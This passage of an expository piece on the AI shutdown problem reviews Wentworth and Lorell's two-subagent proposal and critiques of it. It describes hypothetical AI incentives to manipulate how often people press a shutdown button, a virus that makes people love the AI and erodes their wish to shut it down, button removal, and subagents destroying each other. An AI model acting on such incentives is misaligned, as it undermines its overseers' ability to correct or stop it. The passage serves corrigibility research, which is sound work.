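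*A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (John Wentworth and David Lorell, 2024) proposes dividing the AI into two subagents, one with the ordinary goal and one that wants a safe shutdown. Each can veto any action, in which case the AI takes a default action. The subagents could bargain, but *Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn't solve the Shutdown Problem* (A.H., 2024) found that ordinary bargaining over expected utilities isn't enough. To see one reason, suppose one subagent gets utility 1 if the AI keeps running and the other gets 1 if it shuts down. If the chance of shutdown is s, the Nash product is s(1 − s), which is highest when s is one half. If people would press the button only 10 percent of the time, the AI therefore has a reason to make them press it more often.

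Wentworth and Lorell avoid this by having each subagent plan for a hypothetical case. The first maximises its expected utility as if someone had set the button to "unpressed" from outside, whatever else happens, and the second does the same for "pressed". Each plans as if it can't influence the button, so neither will use resources to try. In both subagents' calculations, an arm that presses the button on tails has no effect on it. The second subagent can also veto successors that wouldn't shut down, which utility indifference couldn't ensure.

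A commenter on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* argued that the combined AI must violate independence, because it should prefer a lottery between the two button states to having either one for certain. Wentworth replied that this isn't obvious, since the subagents negotiate over many things at once and may end up acting like a single expected utility maximiser. That maximiser's probabilities for the button would then reflect the subagents' bargaining power rather than the evidence.

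Whether Wentworth is right depends on the bargain. If the subagents use the Nash product, their joint choices can violate independence, as Alice and Bob's did. If they agree on fixed weights, the AI maximises

w₁ × E[u₁ | button set to unpressed] + w₂ × E[u₂ | button set to pressed].

A utility function can represent this formula if each outcome includes both what would happen with the button unpressed and what would happen with it pressed, although a commenter on *An Impossibility Proof* who proposed almost the same formula thought that none could. Koch and colleagues used this longer list of outcomes for medical decisions. On that list the formula is an ordinary expected utility and satisfies independence. Mixing in a third option changes both terms in the same proportion, so the reversal that affected POST-agents can't occur.

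Here too, the AI bets badly. With a weight of 0.9 on "unpressed" and utility measured in money, it bets as if there were a 90 percent chance that nobody will press the button, even if it knows a press is almost certain. Another commenter worried that the shutdown subagent would veto long-term investments because it always plans for an imminent press. Wentworth answered that this depends on the utility function designers give the subagent.

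The formula fits the idea that corrigibility concerns what would happen if people tried to shut the AI down, not how likely they are to try. The commenter on *An Impossibility Proof* illustrates this with an AI that can raise human intelligence either through careful studies or with a fast-acting virus that also makes people love the AI. Nobody is likely to press the button in either case, so the condition of sane pure bets favours the virus, which is faster. But the virus would take away people's ability to want a shutdown. Wentworth and Lorell's design doesn't clearly rule out the virus, because it fixes the state of the button and not the wishes of the people who might press it. Wentworth also agreed that the second subagent wouldn't veto removing the button. The hope is only that the first subagent has no reason to remove it.

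An AI with fixed weights would have little reason to rewrite its goals, since a successor with the same formula would best serve those goals. It would even give up something to make its successors obey shutdown commands. The subagents are less stable. The first is certain that nobody will press the button, so it sees the second mainly as an obstacle, and one reader expected each to try to destroy the other to escape its veto. The design also relies on beliefs about the button that contradict the rest of the AI's knowledge. If the AI learned to correct these beliefs, each subagent would again have a reason to influence the button.
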